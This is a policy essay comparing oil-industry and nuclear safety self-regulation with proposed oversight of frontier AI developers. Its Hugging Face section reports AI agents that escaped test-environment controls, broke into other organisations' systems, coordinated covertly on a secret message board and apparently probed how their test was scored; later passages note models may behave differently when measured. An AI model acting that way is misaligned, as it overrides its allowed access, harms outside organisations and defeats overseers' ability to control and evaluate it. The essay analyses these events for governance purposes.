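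Frost reported that 85% of the fatal incidents in 2025 involved a breach of at least one rule, and that the figure had been between 75% and 93% every year since 2018. He concluded that the industry knows which controls work but applies them inconsistently. That is a reasonable reading, but the percentage is weaker evidence for it than it seems. IOGP chose the rules because they covered the common ways workers die, so most later deaths were likely to involve one of them. The percentage also doesn't show the cause of a breach. A worker may have skipped a step because the schedule left no time for it.

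The rules for individual workers do little to prevent accidents that begin with a design decision months earlier. At Macondo, no such rule would have stopped the use of a cement mixture that had failed its laboratory tests.

### BP's good numbers

In its sustainability review for 2009, BP reported that since 1999 "injury rates and spills have reduced by approximately 75%". The National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill quoted this claim in *Changing Business as Usual* and compared it with BP's accidents over the same period. In 2000, BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland had a power failure, a burst steam pipe and a refinery fire within two weeks. The Texas City explosion followed in 2005, and the Alaskan pipeline leaked in 2006.

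After Texas City, BP set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel found that BP's management had not distinguished process safety from occupational safety, which concerns slips, sprains and other workplace injuries. The Chemical Safety Board, which had asked for the panel, noted that BP had aimed to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, though much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair.

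The commission gives no indication that BP invented the 75% figure. A company can reduce minor injuries with gloves, handrails and reminders while its pipes corrode. If it has a 1 in 20 chance of a major explosion each year, it has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one. Its injury rate could fall in each of those years while the risk of an explosion stayed the same.

In early 2010, even a careful reader would have found encouraging signs about BP. The expert who monitored its response to the Baker panel reported significant improvements at its US refineries, though much work remained. BP's drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent.

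The wider industry had a similar problem. Trade groups cited falling injury rates in 2009, but that trend did not show that workers in US waters were dying at more than four times the European rate. The comparison depends on which deaths each country counts. A radio station's review of federal data, relayed by Bud's Offshore Energy, found that nearly half of the known deaths of offshore workers in the Gulf from 2005 to 2019 fell outside the US regulator's reporting criteria.

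The same blog disputes the idea that companies paid too much attention to personal safety at the expense of process safety (Bud's Offshore Energy). It has a point, since 35 of the 52 deaths in IOGP's 2025 figures came from accidents that killed one person. Companies need to measure both, and BP's mistake was to treat its personal safety measures as evidence about process safety.

### Measures of process safety

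API and IOGP have since developed measures aimed at major accidents. These measures count losses of containment, in which oil, gas or another material escapes from the equipment meant to hold it. API's scheme for refineries, which IOGP adapted for drilling and production, has four tiers. Tier 1 covers the releases with the most serious consequences, Tier 2 covers less severe releases, Tier 3 covers warnings such as near-misses, and Tier 4 covers how well a company runs its safety work, for instance whether maintenance is overdue. IOGP publishes figures only for Tiers 1 and 2 because it intends the other two mainly for companies' internal use.

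These figures are much more relevant to a blowout than the injury rate, but they can mislead in a similar way. In IOGP's (2026) data, companies reported 182 Tier 1 events in 2022 and 188 in 2024, yet the rate per million hours fell from 0.12 to 0.08 because the related hours worked rose from 1,509 million to 2,234 million. Hours worked are also an odd basis for a leak rate, since leaks depend more on the amount and condition of the equipment.

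Three fatal Tier 1 events in 2024 are missing from IOGP's main figures because the companies involved did not take part in its process safety survey. IOGP describes the events so that others can learn from them. It also warns that its process safety data are "not necessarily representative" of the industry (IOGP (2026)).

Companies choose the causes that IOGP records for their own accidents. Over eight years they assigned inadequate maintenance, inspection or testing to Tier 1 events 461 times, and poor leadership or organisational culture 25 times. Companies may be under-reporting poor leadership, since outside investigators blamed management heavily for Texas City and Macondo, but it may also have been a rare cause.

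### Sharing near-misses offshore

Companies can learn as much from a near-miss as from an accident. Since 2013, COS members have voluntarily sent it accounts of both, which it publishes as one-page "Safety Shares" without company names. Crews can read about a falling pipe or a failed lift before they start a similar job. Russell Holmes, the director of COS, credits the programme with measurable results. In 2023 members reported no deaths, no serious losses of well control, and 51% fewer lifting incidents than in 2020.

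Sharing these accounts is useful, but the results are weak evidence that it improves safety. COS members worked about 55 million hours in 2023. At IOGP's worldwide rate for that year, that many hours would lead to about 0.45 deaths on average, so members had roughly a 64% chance of a year without any deaths even if they were no safer than average. The "three zeroes" that API publicised from the centre's first report, for deaths, well control and large spills (Green), are weak evidence for the same reason.

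COS also misses many accidents. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy compared COS's reports with federal records for 2020 to 2024 and found that COS had counted three of the 12 occupational deaths. Most of the others involved operators that do not belong to COS, but one worker died in 2024 during an operation for a member. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, is not a member, and neither are the contractors that run most platforms in shallow water. The blog argues that every operator should have to report and that reports should name the companies responsible for the most serious incidents.

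Naming companies would make them more accountable but could make them less willing to report near-misses. The US government has tried to avoid this problem with SafeOCS, a confidential system for reporting near-misses, which BSEE launched in May 2015 (Marine Link's *BSEE Launches Efforts to Reduce Offshore Risk* (2015)). A federal statistics agency runs it, and neither the public nor BSEE can see details that identify a company or worker, according to SafeOCS. An article in JPT says the system was needed because industry associations and the regulator had typically collected data only on incidents that companies were legally required to report, so a pattern in smaller events could go unnoticed until a major accident.

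Norway's regulator, Havtil, publishes some of the figures that IOGP leaves to companies. It reported that in 2025 the country's seven onshore petroleum facilities had three near-misses that could have become major accidents, down from six in 2024. It also reported that several facilities were behind on safety-critical maintenance, which can worry a regulator even before a leak occurs.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

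The six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. It covers three subjects, which Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

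A member that discovers a jailbreak can warn the others, who can then test their own models against it. Under the agreement, recipients may use the information only for listed purposes, including improving safeguards, running evaluations and preparing for incidents. They cannot use it to plan a competing product, for example.

This restriction helps the members stay within competition law. Their lawyers helped define the scope of the agreement, and the Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules. But the most useful warning about an accident might describe what an unreleased model did, and a cautious lawyer would probably leave that out because it would also show rivals how far the developer had progressed.

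The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gives no numbers and names no model that became safer, so outsiders cannot judge how much members share. COS at least lets anyone download its Safety Shares. The Forum has a better reason than COS for secrecy, since a published jailbreak helps attackers, but it could publish totals without that risk. It also plans to try sharing with non-member developers.

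The Forum distinguishes between sharing information, which is voluntary and continuous, and reporting incidents to an authority, which the law may require. It thinks near-misses belong mostly in voluntary channels. If the law required companies to report every anomaly, the important cases would get lost. Companies would also share less if joining a sharing scheme created a legal duty to report.

Both concerns are reasonable, and the second also explains why IOGP hides company names. But COS recorded only a quarter of the deaths in the waters it covers, and deaths are much harder to overlook than near-misses. SafeOCS shows that a government body can collect near-miss reports without passing the details to the regulator that might punish a company. The Forum's paper does not discuss that option.

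### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their cyber abilities. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into those of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. A research model that OpenAI had never released, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

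OpenAI published its first account on 21 July and updated it later that month (OpenAI (2026)). It brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and it asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, to assess how the models had behaved. On 5 August it disclosed at a security conference that the agents had coordinated on a secret message board. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune (2026)). METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

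The accounts differ on why the agents did it. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would not stop a model that was trying to understand the scoring.

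OpenAI acknowledged in its report that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The models had also entered other companies' systems. The behaviour had first appeared in May, more than two months before the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security (CyberScoop's *OpenAI*).

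OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, the week of the attack, so the account of the warnings missed earlier comes from OpenAI itself. BP's investigation of Macondo was also narrow. Richard Sears, the commission's chief scientific adviser, remarked that BP seemed to date the accident to the night of the explosion, although its origins went back more than a year, to the design of the well. OpenAI did better than BP because it examined the earlier months itself and published what it found.

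The Medicare incident, by contrast, took about three months to become public.

### AI figures that could mislead

AI developers could easily produce numbers like BP's. A company might truthfully announce that its public chatbot gives 75% fewer harmful answers than two years ago. Like a drop in minor injuries, that would be useful to know, but it would be little evidence of how the company's agents behave in internal tests. Figures on customer use would not have included the Hugging Face incident, because the model that mainly drove it had no customers.

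Like IOGP's rates per hour, rates per use can fall while the number of incidents rises. If a developer has 20 serious incidents in 10 billion conversations one year and 30 in 30 billion the next, its rate has halved. A developer can also have a low count because it checked less. Suppose one developer reviews a random 10% of its agents' runs and finds five escapes, while another reviews every run and finds 30. The first appears six times safer, but it has probably had about 50 escapes.

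Jailbreak tests are useful for comparing safeguards, but a developer can improve its score by training against the known attacks, and the score does not show how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Counts of threats shared through the Forum would be no better a measure of safety, because they could rise when members cooperate more or when attacks become more frequent.

The oil industry's four tiers could be a model for a better set of figures. An AI version might look like this, though developers and outside experts would need to agree on the definitions.

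| Tier | Oil and gas | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with serious consequences | An agent enters another organisation's systems without permission |
| 2 | A less severe release | An agent leaves its test environment but stays within the developer's systems |
| 3 | A near-miss or other warning | A control stops an agent that is trying to get out |
| 4 | Overdue maintenance | Security alerts that nobody has reviewed, or known weaknesses past their repair date |

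Each developer would also have to report how many agent runs it had reviewed. On this scale, OpenAI would probably have recorded several Tier 2 events before July, and the incidents involving other companies would have been Tier 1. A rising count in May or June might have prompted OpenAI's managers to act, although they already had the warnings and did not act on them.

### No shared record of near-misses

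No organisation appears to collect reports of near-misses from all the frontier developers. California, New York and the European Union require reports of incidents above certain thresholds, but many escapes from a test environment would fall below them. The Forum has only six members and shares information about threats rather than keeping a record of accidents. SAFA's planners intend to write rules on reporting incidents, but had published none by early December 2026.

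The Forum's agreement would probably have let OpenAI warn other developers in May, since it covers models that act autonomously. Whether OpenAI did so is not public. The agreement is voluntary, so OpenAI had no duty to send a warning. Hugging Face is not a member and would not have received one.

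## What stronger self-regulation has needed

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry-funded body, inspects every American nuclear plant and runs a private online portal where plants can read about one another's mistakes. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster cited INPO as a model for the oil industry, while Demis Hassabis based his plan for AI on FINRA, the brokerage regulator. INPO and FINRA have far more power over companies than API, COS or the Frontier Model Forum, and each gets that power from a different source.

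### How INPO inspects a plant

In March 1979 a reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission called for strict federal rules and told the industry to police its own standards. Two months later, in December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Lessons Learned*, by the Deepwater Horizon commission, describes INPO's methods, with figures from around 2010.

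INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other plants for that one inspection. Peer evaluators could not come from the company being inspected.

An inspection took five or six weeks:

1. The team spent two weeks analysing data that the plant had sent in advance.
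2. It spent two weeks at the plant, where it watched the staff at work and tested operators in a simulator.
3. It took a week to review its findings and write the report.
4. It sometimes spent another week going over the report with INPO's president.

INPO's inspectors looked at how a plant trained its people and how it investigated and corrected its own errors, and INPO discouraged them from working through checklists. The plant then had to say what it would do about each problem. INPO followed weak plants more closely and arranged for stronger plants to help them.

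Each company paid the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) according to the number of reactors it owned, so INPO did not lose clients by writing harsh reports. INPO also matched industry salaries, which a government agency usually cannot do. Its 2010 budget of $99 million, about $1.5 million per site, was nearly ten times the 2026 budget of the federal testing centre for AI.

### Grades and insurance premiums

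INPO gave every site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Each November its president gathered the chief executives of the 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, another 40% to 50% got a 2, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4, which would be seven to ten sites. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant serious operational problems and a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

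The other executives had reason to care, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They sometimes lent staff to a struggling company.

The grades also affected what nuclear companies paid for insurance. The companies insure their plants against damage and lost power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, which charged sites with better grades lower premiums. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies. A company that left INPO would have had to tell the insurer promptly and show that it had equivalent oversight. According to the commission, no company had ever left, and the insurer's board would quickly have discussed cancelling the cover of any that did.

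### Peach Bottom

INPO earned its reputation for toughness at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the company's response, so it scheduled more inspections and wrote letters explaining its concerns in more detail.

In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric then submitted a recovery plan, which a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. INPO criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

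The commission took the case as proof of INPO's clout. But more than two years of INPO inspections, meetings and letters had failed to fix the plant before the NRC closed it. INPO's criticism of the recovery plan was so influential partly because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart the reactors.

### What the public cannot see

INPO shows a plant's assessment only to utility chief executives and site managers. It meets with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and notifies the agency of serious problems at particular plants. People who live near a plant cannot look up its grade. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* that the NRC could withhold reports INPO had given it voluntarily.

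Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, and executives might fight over grades if they were published. But secrecy also leaves outsiders with little way to check INPO's work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting plants without enough rigour, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant during the years the corrosion was developing.

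The nuclear industry's safety record improved after 1979. The commission credited the industry with far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in radiation accident rates since the 1980s. INPO probably helped, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every American nuclear plant belonged to INPO, so nobody can separate the two effects.

### FINRA's legal powers

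FINRA's power comes from Congress. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed brokers to form associations that, once registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), could discipline their members. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the main such association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

Membership was voluntary for the first 45 years. In 1983 Congress required nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels today generally has to stop doing that business.

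FINRA examines its members, and when it suspects a violation it can bring a case before a hearing panel. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar individuals from the industry. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA imposed the largest penalty in its history in June 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million.

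The SEC supervises FINRA closely. FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment, and most cannot take effect until the SEC approves them. The SEC can also inspect FINRA and change its rules. Brokerages fund FINRA through fees, but its board has more public members than industry members. The industry lobbies through a separate trade association.

### FINRA's critics

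Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, while his brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor. FINRA's own 2009 review found that its examiners had come across facts that deserved more inquiry. FINRA had strong power over brokers, but it said it had no authority over Madoff's investment advice business, where the fraud took place.

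Punishment does not always keep offenders out of an industry. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. Those with a record were five times as likely to commit misconduct as the average adviser. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. The economists could do this research because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, whereas INPO keeps its grades private.

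Other critics think FINRA has too much power for a private body. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred it from expelling Alpine Securities, a brokerage, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it likely that an expulsion without that review would unlawfully hand government power to a private organisation. If Congress ever made membership of an AI standards body compulsory, it would probably need to let a public agency review expulsions before they took effect.

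### The investment banks, 2004 to 2008

The SEC also tried voluntary supervision. Congress had not given any agency clear power over the parent companies of the big investment banks, and in 2004 the SEC tried to fill the gap with the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined. They had good reasons to, because European regulators would otherwise have supervised them and the SEC let participants use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed.

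According to the commission's summary, the SEC had left the banks to assess their own risks. The banks badly underestimated what a sharp fall in house prices would do to their mortgage investments. Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September. Later that month the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme, saying it had been "fundamentally flawed" from the start because the banks could opt in or out.

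Voluntary membership was not the only problem, and a compulsory programme with the same staff might have failed too. The SEC's inspector general found that SEC staff had noticed Bear Stearns's heavy concentration in mortgage securities but had not made the firm reduce the risk. Washington Mutual, a savings bank under compulsory federal supervision, also failed in September 2008.

The commission's other example of failure more closely resembled the offshore case. Electric utilities opposed federal and state rules on coal ash, the toxic waste from power stations. An industry group offered a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash slurry.

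### An INPO for oil

In December 2010 the commission's staff suggested a safety body for offshore drilling that could carry out independent audits and hand out rewards and sanctions. Insurance Journal's *White House Panel* reported that some commissioners thought companies might have to join before drilling in areas that regulators considered risky. The government could require this because it owns the offshore oil and sets the lease terms.

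The commission's final report called for an institute staffed by its own inspectors and by experts on loan from companies. Members would have to adopt safety standards promptly and make their contractors follow them. The institute would draw on the strictest standards in the world, whether or not API had written them. Companies could report their audit scores to their boards and insurers, giving both a reason to press for improvement.

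The commission also saw that the nuclear model fitted oil badly in several ways:

- Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while rigs move between sites with different geology and equipment.
- The offshore industry ranges from global companies to small independents, which makes it harder to organise than 26 utilities.
- Inspectors on loan from a competitor might see confidential technology.
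- Companies that agreed on safety measures might later face antitrust claims.

These differences do not rule out an INPO for oil. The nuclear industry was also fragmented before Three Mile Island, with each utility behaving like an "island unto itself". The number of exploratory rigs was comparable to the number of nuclear sites, so an oil institute could have started with the riskiest wells and added other facilities later.

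The industry set up COS two months after the final report. It differed from the commission's proposal on almost every point.

| | The commission's institute | COS |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to API | Entirely separate | Part of API |
| Who inspects | The institute's own staff and experts on loan | Private firms that the operator chooses and COS accredits |
| Result | A score that goes to the board and insurers | A certificate, with no grade |
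| Membership | Possibly a condition of drilling in risky areas | Voluntary |
| Sanctions | The staff wanted rewards and penalties | Withdrawing a certificate or accreditation |

Federal law made up for some of this by requiring every operator to have a SEMS audit, whether or not it joins COS. But no executive has to explain a bad grade in front of competitors. BSEE found that companies kept failing on the same five elements, which suggests that such pressure might have helped.

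### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, was "probably only a few short years away". He wanted the standards body he proposed in July to have federal oversight and a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

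The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* describes a proposed body that would choose and regularly update benchmarks. It would treat any model that met them as frontier-class, whichever country it came from and whether or not its developer had released the weights. Models from start-ups and universities would be exempt if they fell short of the benchmarks. Developers would at first volunteer frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, attempts to get round safeguards and signs of deception. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests that concerned national security.

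Hassabis expected the body to revise its tests every quarter at first, whereas API normally reviews a standard every five years. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. He also proposed encouraging, but not requiring, developers to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff and fund safety research.

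The plan would become stricter once the tests had proved reliable, requiring a frontier model to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) highlighted another power, to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted.

It was unclear why foreign developers would submit to an American body. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* noted that access to the American market was the only reason Hassabis offered, and that China had called for a global organisation open to every country. Chinese developers that did little business in the United States could ignore the tests. Congress would need to pass a law before anyone could block a release, and Hassabis did not say how long the voluntary stage should last, though American offshore operators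 spent 17 years in theirs.

### How SAFA compares

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power for the Frontier Model Forum and for a consortium around the US AI Safety Institute, now the federal testing centre. They made five recommendations to AI consortia and two to national regulators. They argued that voluntary initiatives can apply companies' expertise to new risks without burdening the companies excessively.

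INPO's example supports that view. But aviation and nuclear power both have strong federal regulators that can ground an aircraft or close a plant, so their success does not show that a consortium can work without one. The table adds FINRA and the investment bank programme, and compares all three cases with the reported plans for SAFA.

| What helped the successful bodies | INPO | FINRA | Investment bank programme | SAFA as reported |
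|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is costly | Yes, a company could lose its insurance | Yes, a firm could lose its business | No, banks could opt out | No cost reported; membership terms undecided |
| A regulator can act on bad findings | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC has its own powers over brokerages | The SEC had little legal power over parent companies | No government oversight; the federal testing centre cannot block a release |
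| Skilled inspectors who do not depend on the company they inspect | Own staff, plus experts from other companies | Own examiners | SEC staff, relying partly on the banks' own models | Would set auditors' qualifications; own testing undecided |
| Someone with influence sees the results | Other chief executives, the insurer and sometimes the NRC | The SEC, and the public for disciplinary records | The SEC, which did not act on warnings | Rules on incident reports planned; who would see test results not reported |

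Three cases cannot prove that all four conditions are necessary, and the Madoff fraud shows that a body can meet them and still fail. But SAFA's reported plans do not clearly meet any of them, nor did the investment banks' programme.

SAFA's biggest weakness is probably that developers can leave with little penalty. Suppose a test result would delay a new model by two months, and the model would earn its developer $500 million a month. Obeying SAFA would cost the developer $1 billion, while leaving would cause it some embarrassment. A brokerage has much more reason to obey FINRA, because it would lose the right to deal with the public if it left.

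SAFA's small size makes this worse. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so expelling one does it little harm, but SAFA would lose a third of its founders if Google, OpenAI or Anthropic left. INPO's private meeting would also work less well with three chief executives than with 26. An executive who got a bad grade would have to explain it to two direct rivals, who could use it to win customers. Each executive would also have a reason to want the other two companies graded poorly. Independent graders would help with that last problem, but the others would remain unless SAFA had many more members.

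The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) benefited because every US nuclear operator joined. Meta is unlikely to join a shared AI industry body by choice, because Mark Zuckerberg opposes one.

Hassabis's proposal would have met the first two conditions better than SAFA, because it had federal oversight and a route to compulsory tests. The companies behind SAFA lost federal oversight through no choice of their own when the White House draft stalled. Some of them still want the government to have legal powers. On 30 November Dario Amodei suggested that Congress authorize the government to block training or releases, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (Ya Libnan). Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI (Stan).

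SAFA could meet some of the conditions without waiting for Congress. It could hire its own testers at industry salaries, as INPO did, and charge members a fixed share of their spending on computing power, so that a harsh report would not reduce its income. It could agree to send serious findings to the federal testing centre, which could at least publish them. Insurers could make leaving more expensive by charging higher premiums to developers outside SAFA. But nuclear operators already owned a mutual insurer that covered all of them, and none of the reports on SAFA mentions insurers.

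## Differences between offshore drilling and AI development that limit the comparison

The oil industry's record is a useful guide to AI only if the conditions behind its failures also exist in AI, and some of them do not. The two industries differ in how much power governments have over companies, how well anyone understands the hazards, how many companies there are, how fast the technology changes, and how much a disaster would cost the company that caused it. AI company leaders also publicly ask for regulation, which API did not do when MMS proposed compulsory safety programmes.

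### Leases, permits and export controls

A company needs a government lease, a government-approved exploration plan and a permit for each well before it can drill in deep US waters. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the government stopped work on 33 deepwater exploration wells. It lifted the ban in October 2010 but withheld permits until companies showed they could cap a blown-out well on the seabed. Companies pooled money for the equipment, and the regulator issued the first deepwater permit under the new rules in February 2011.

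Federal authority over offshore drilling had achieved little before the 2010 Macondo blowout. The Minerals Management Service approved BP's plan for the well in 2009 and exempted it from a detailed environmental review. The agency also collected the government's share of oil revenue, which gave it a reason to want more drilling.

AI developers need no federal licence to train or release a model, but the government has other ways to stop them. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models temporarily in June 2026 after the Commerce Department applied export controls. The White House also reportedly urged OpenAI to restrict its next release. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this a "de facto" licensing scheme.

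Both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations, and a developer cannot plan its safety work around unwritten requirements. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, consider this kind of presidential action less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary regulation.

A long voluntary period is more likely in AI because a federal agency would need a new law before it could make a frontier AI standard compulsory. Congress had already given MMS power over drilling, so the agency could make RP 75 compulsory whenever it chose. Congress could also limit the power of the states, which have acted first on AI. A draft House bill in June would have barred them for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory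 Standard*.

The government's own interests could also interfere with oversight, as they did at MMS. President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### What engineers know

Drillers have used blowout preventers since the 1920s, and engineers understand how pressure behaves in a well. They knew before Macondo that pressure should not build up in a sealed well. Where API's documents fell short, it was mostly because they did not require practices that good engineers already followed. RP 941 was an exception because its curve for carbon steel was wrong.

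AI developers often lack that knowledge. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024), a chapter on how to regulate frontier AI, assumes that the risks are poorly understood and that many safety practices are still new. If this is right, an AI standard may be vague because its writers honestly do not know what to require, though outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from reluctance to spend money. API had less of an excuse when it declined to make refineries check their operating temperatures.

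AI models are also harder to test, because a model, unlike a well, might change its behaviour when someone is measuring it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to work out how their test was scored. A model that works this out could pass a test without being safe.

The gap is smaller for the most difficult drilling. When Macondo blew out under about 5,000 feet of water, the industry had no proven way to cap a well at that depth, and BP tried several improvised methods before one worked. The industry's ability to drill in deep water had advanced faster than its ability to deal with accidents there, and critics make the same complaint about AI developers and their models.

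Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with broad principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. They think regulators are better placed to judge a company's practices than to set detailed rules. Britain's offshore safety cases work in a similar way.

Their advice also depends on regulators urgently building expertise, which the federal testing centre lacks the money and leadership to do. MMS came to rely on the industry's engineers even though drilling was an old technology that universities taught. A regulator of frontier AI would probably depend on companies even more, because much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside those companies.

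### A few developers and models that anyone can copy

Frontier developers usually train and test their own models, so warnings have to pass between companies less often than in offshore drilling. Many of the 84 offshore operators that had to check their programmes in the first round of SEMS audits hired rigs and specialist services from contractors. At Macondo, BP, Transocean and Halliburton each held information that the others needed. A developer can still miss warnings within its own organisation, as OpenAI did with warnings about its agents.

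Agreement is also easier with only a few leading developers, but one developer that refuses to join matters more than a small oil operator that does the same. An operator with two wells adds little to the total risk of a blowout, while a developer needs only one dangerous model to cause a catastrophe. InfoCom reports Amodei's argument that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

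Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 9.6%. If a voluntary standard led four of them to cut their own risk to 0.2%, that chance would fall to about 2.8%, and most of the remaining risk would come from the fifth developer, which the standard did not cover.

Late regulation is a bigger problem when developers release open-weight models. Offshore, the government eventually forced the operators that had ignored RP 75 to adopt it. A later rule could stop an AI developer from publishing new weights, but nobody could recall the weights it had already released.

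### Months instead of years

API normally reviews a standard every five years, and BSEE took 41 months to bring Standard 53 into its regulations. AI models change much faster. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, five months after the government restricted its earlier Mythos models. If a generation of models lasted five months, a five-year review cycle would span 12 generations, and BSEE's 41 months would span eight.

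Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly, while AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in about four years. Rules are therefore more likely to become outdated in AI than in offshore drilling, particularly if a law cites a fixed edition of a standard.

The fast pace of AI development also makes caution commercially riskier. When the Macondo well blew out, it was nearly six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. BP had a commercial reason to hurry, but its lease gave it and its partners the exclusive right to drill there, so the oil would still have been theirs after another month of tests. An AI developer has no such right and may lose customers, staff and investors to faster rivals if it waits. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei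 described Anthropic's own six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

On the other hand, AI developers can correct some mistakes much more quickly than oil companies can. Tesoro's heat exchanger, which burst in 2010, dated from a 1971 design decision. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the model's safeguards or withdraw it within a day, if the developer notices the problem and nobody has stolen a copy.

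### Who pays for a disaster

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for an offshore spill must pay for the whole clean-up, even if it was not careless. At the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the Act limited other damages, such as lost fishing income, to $75 million, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. BP gave up that limit, and by 2018 it put the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion.

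The threat of such costs did not make BP careful enough. BP also largely insured itself, so no outside insurer had a strong reason to examine its wells. The mutual insurer of American nuclear plants, by contrast, used INPO's grades to assess the plants it covered.

AI developers face much less settled law than offshore drillers do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. In one of the first important rulings on generative AI, a Munich regional court held Google responsible for false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries (Techdirt). That ruling offers little guidance on who should pay if an agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers.

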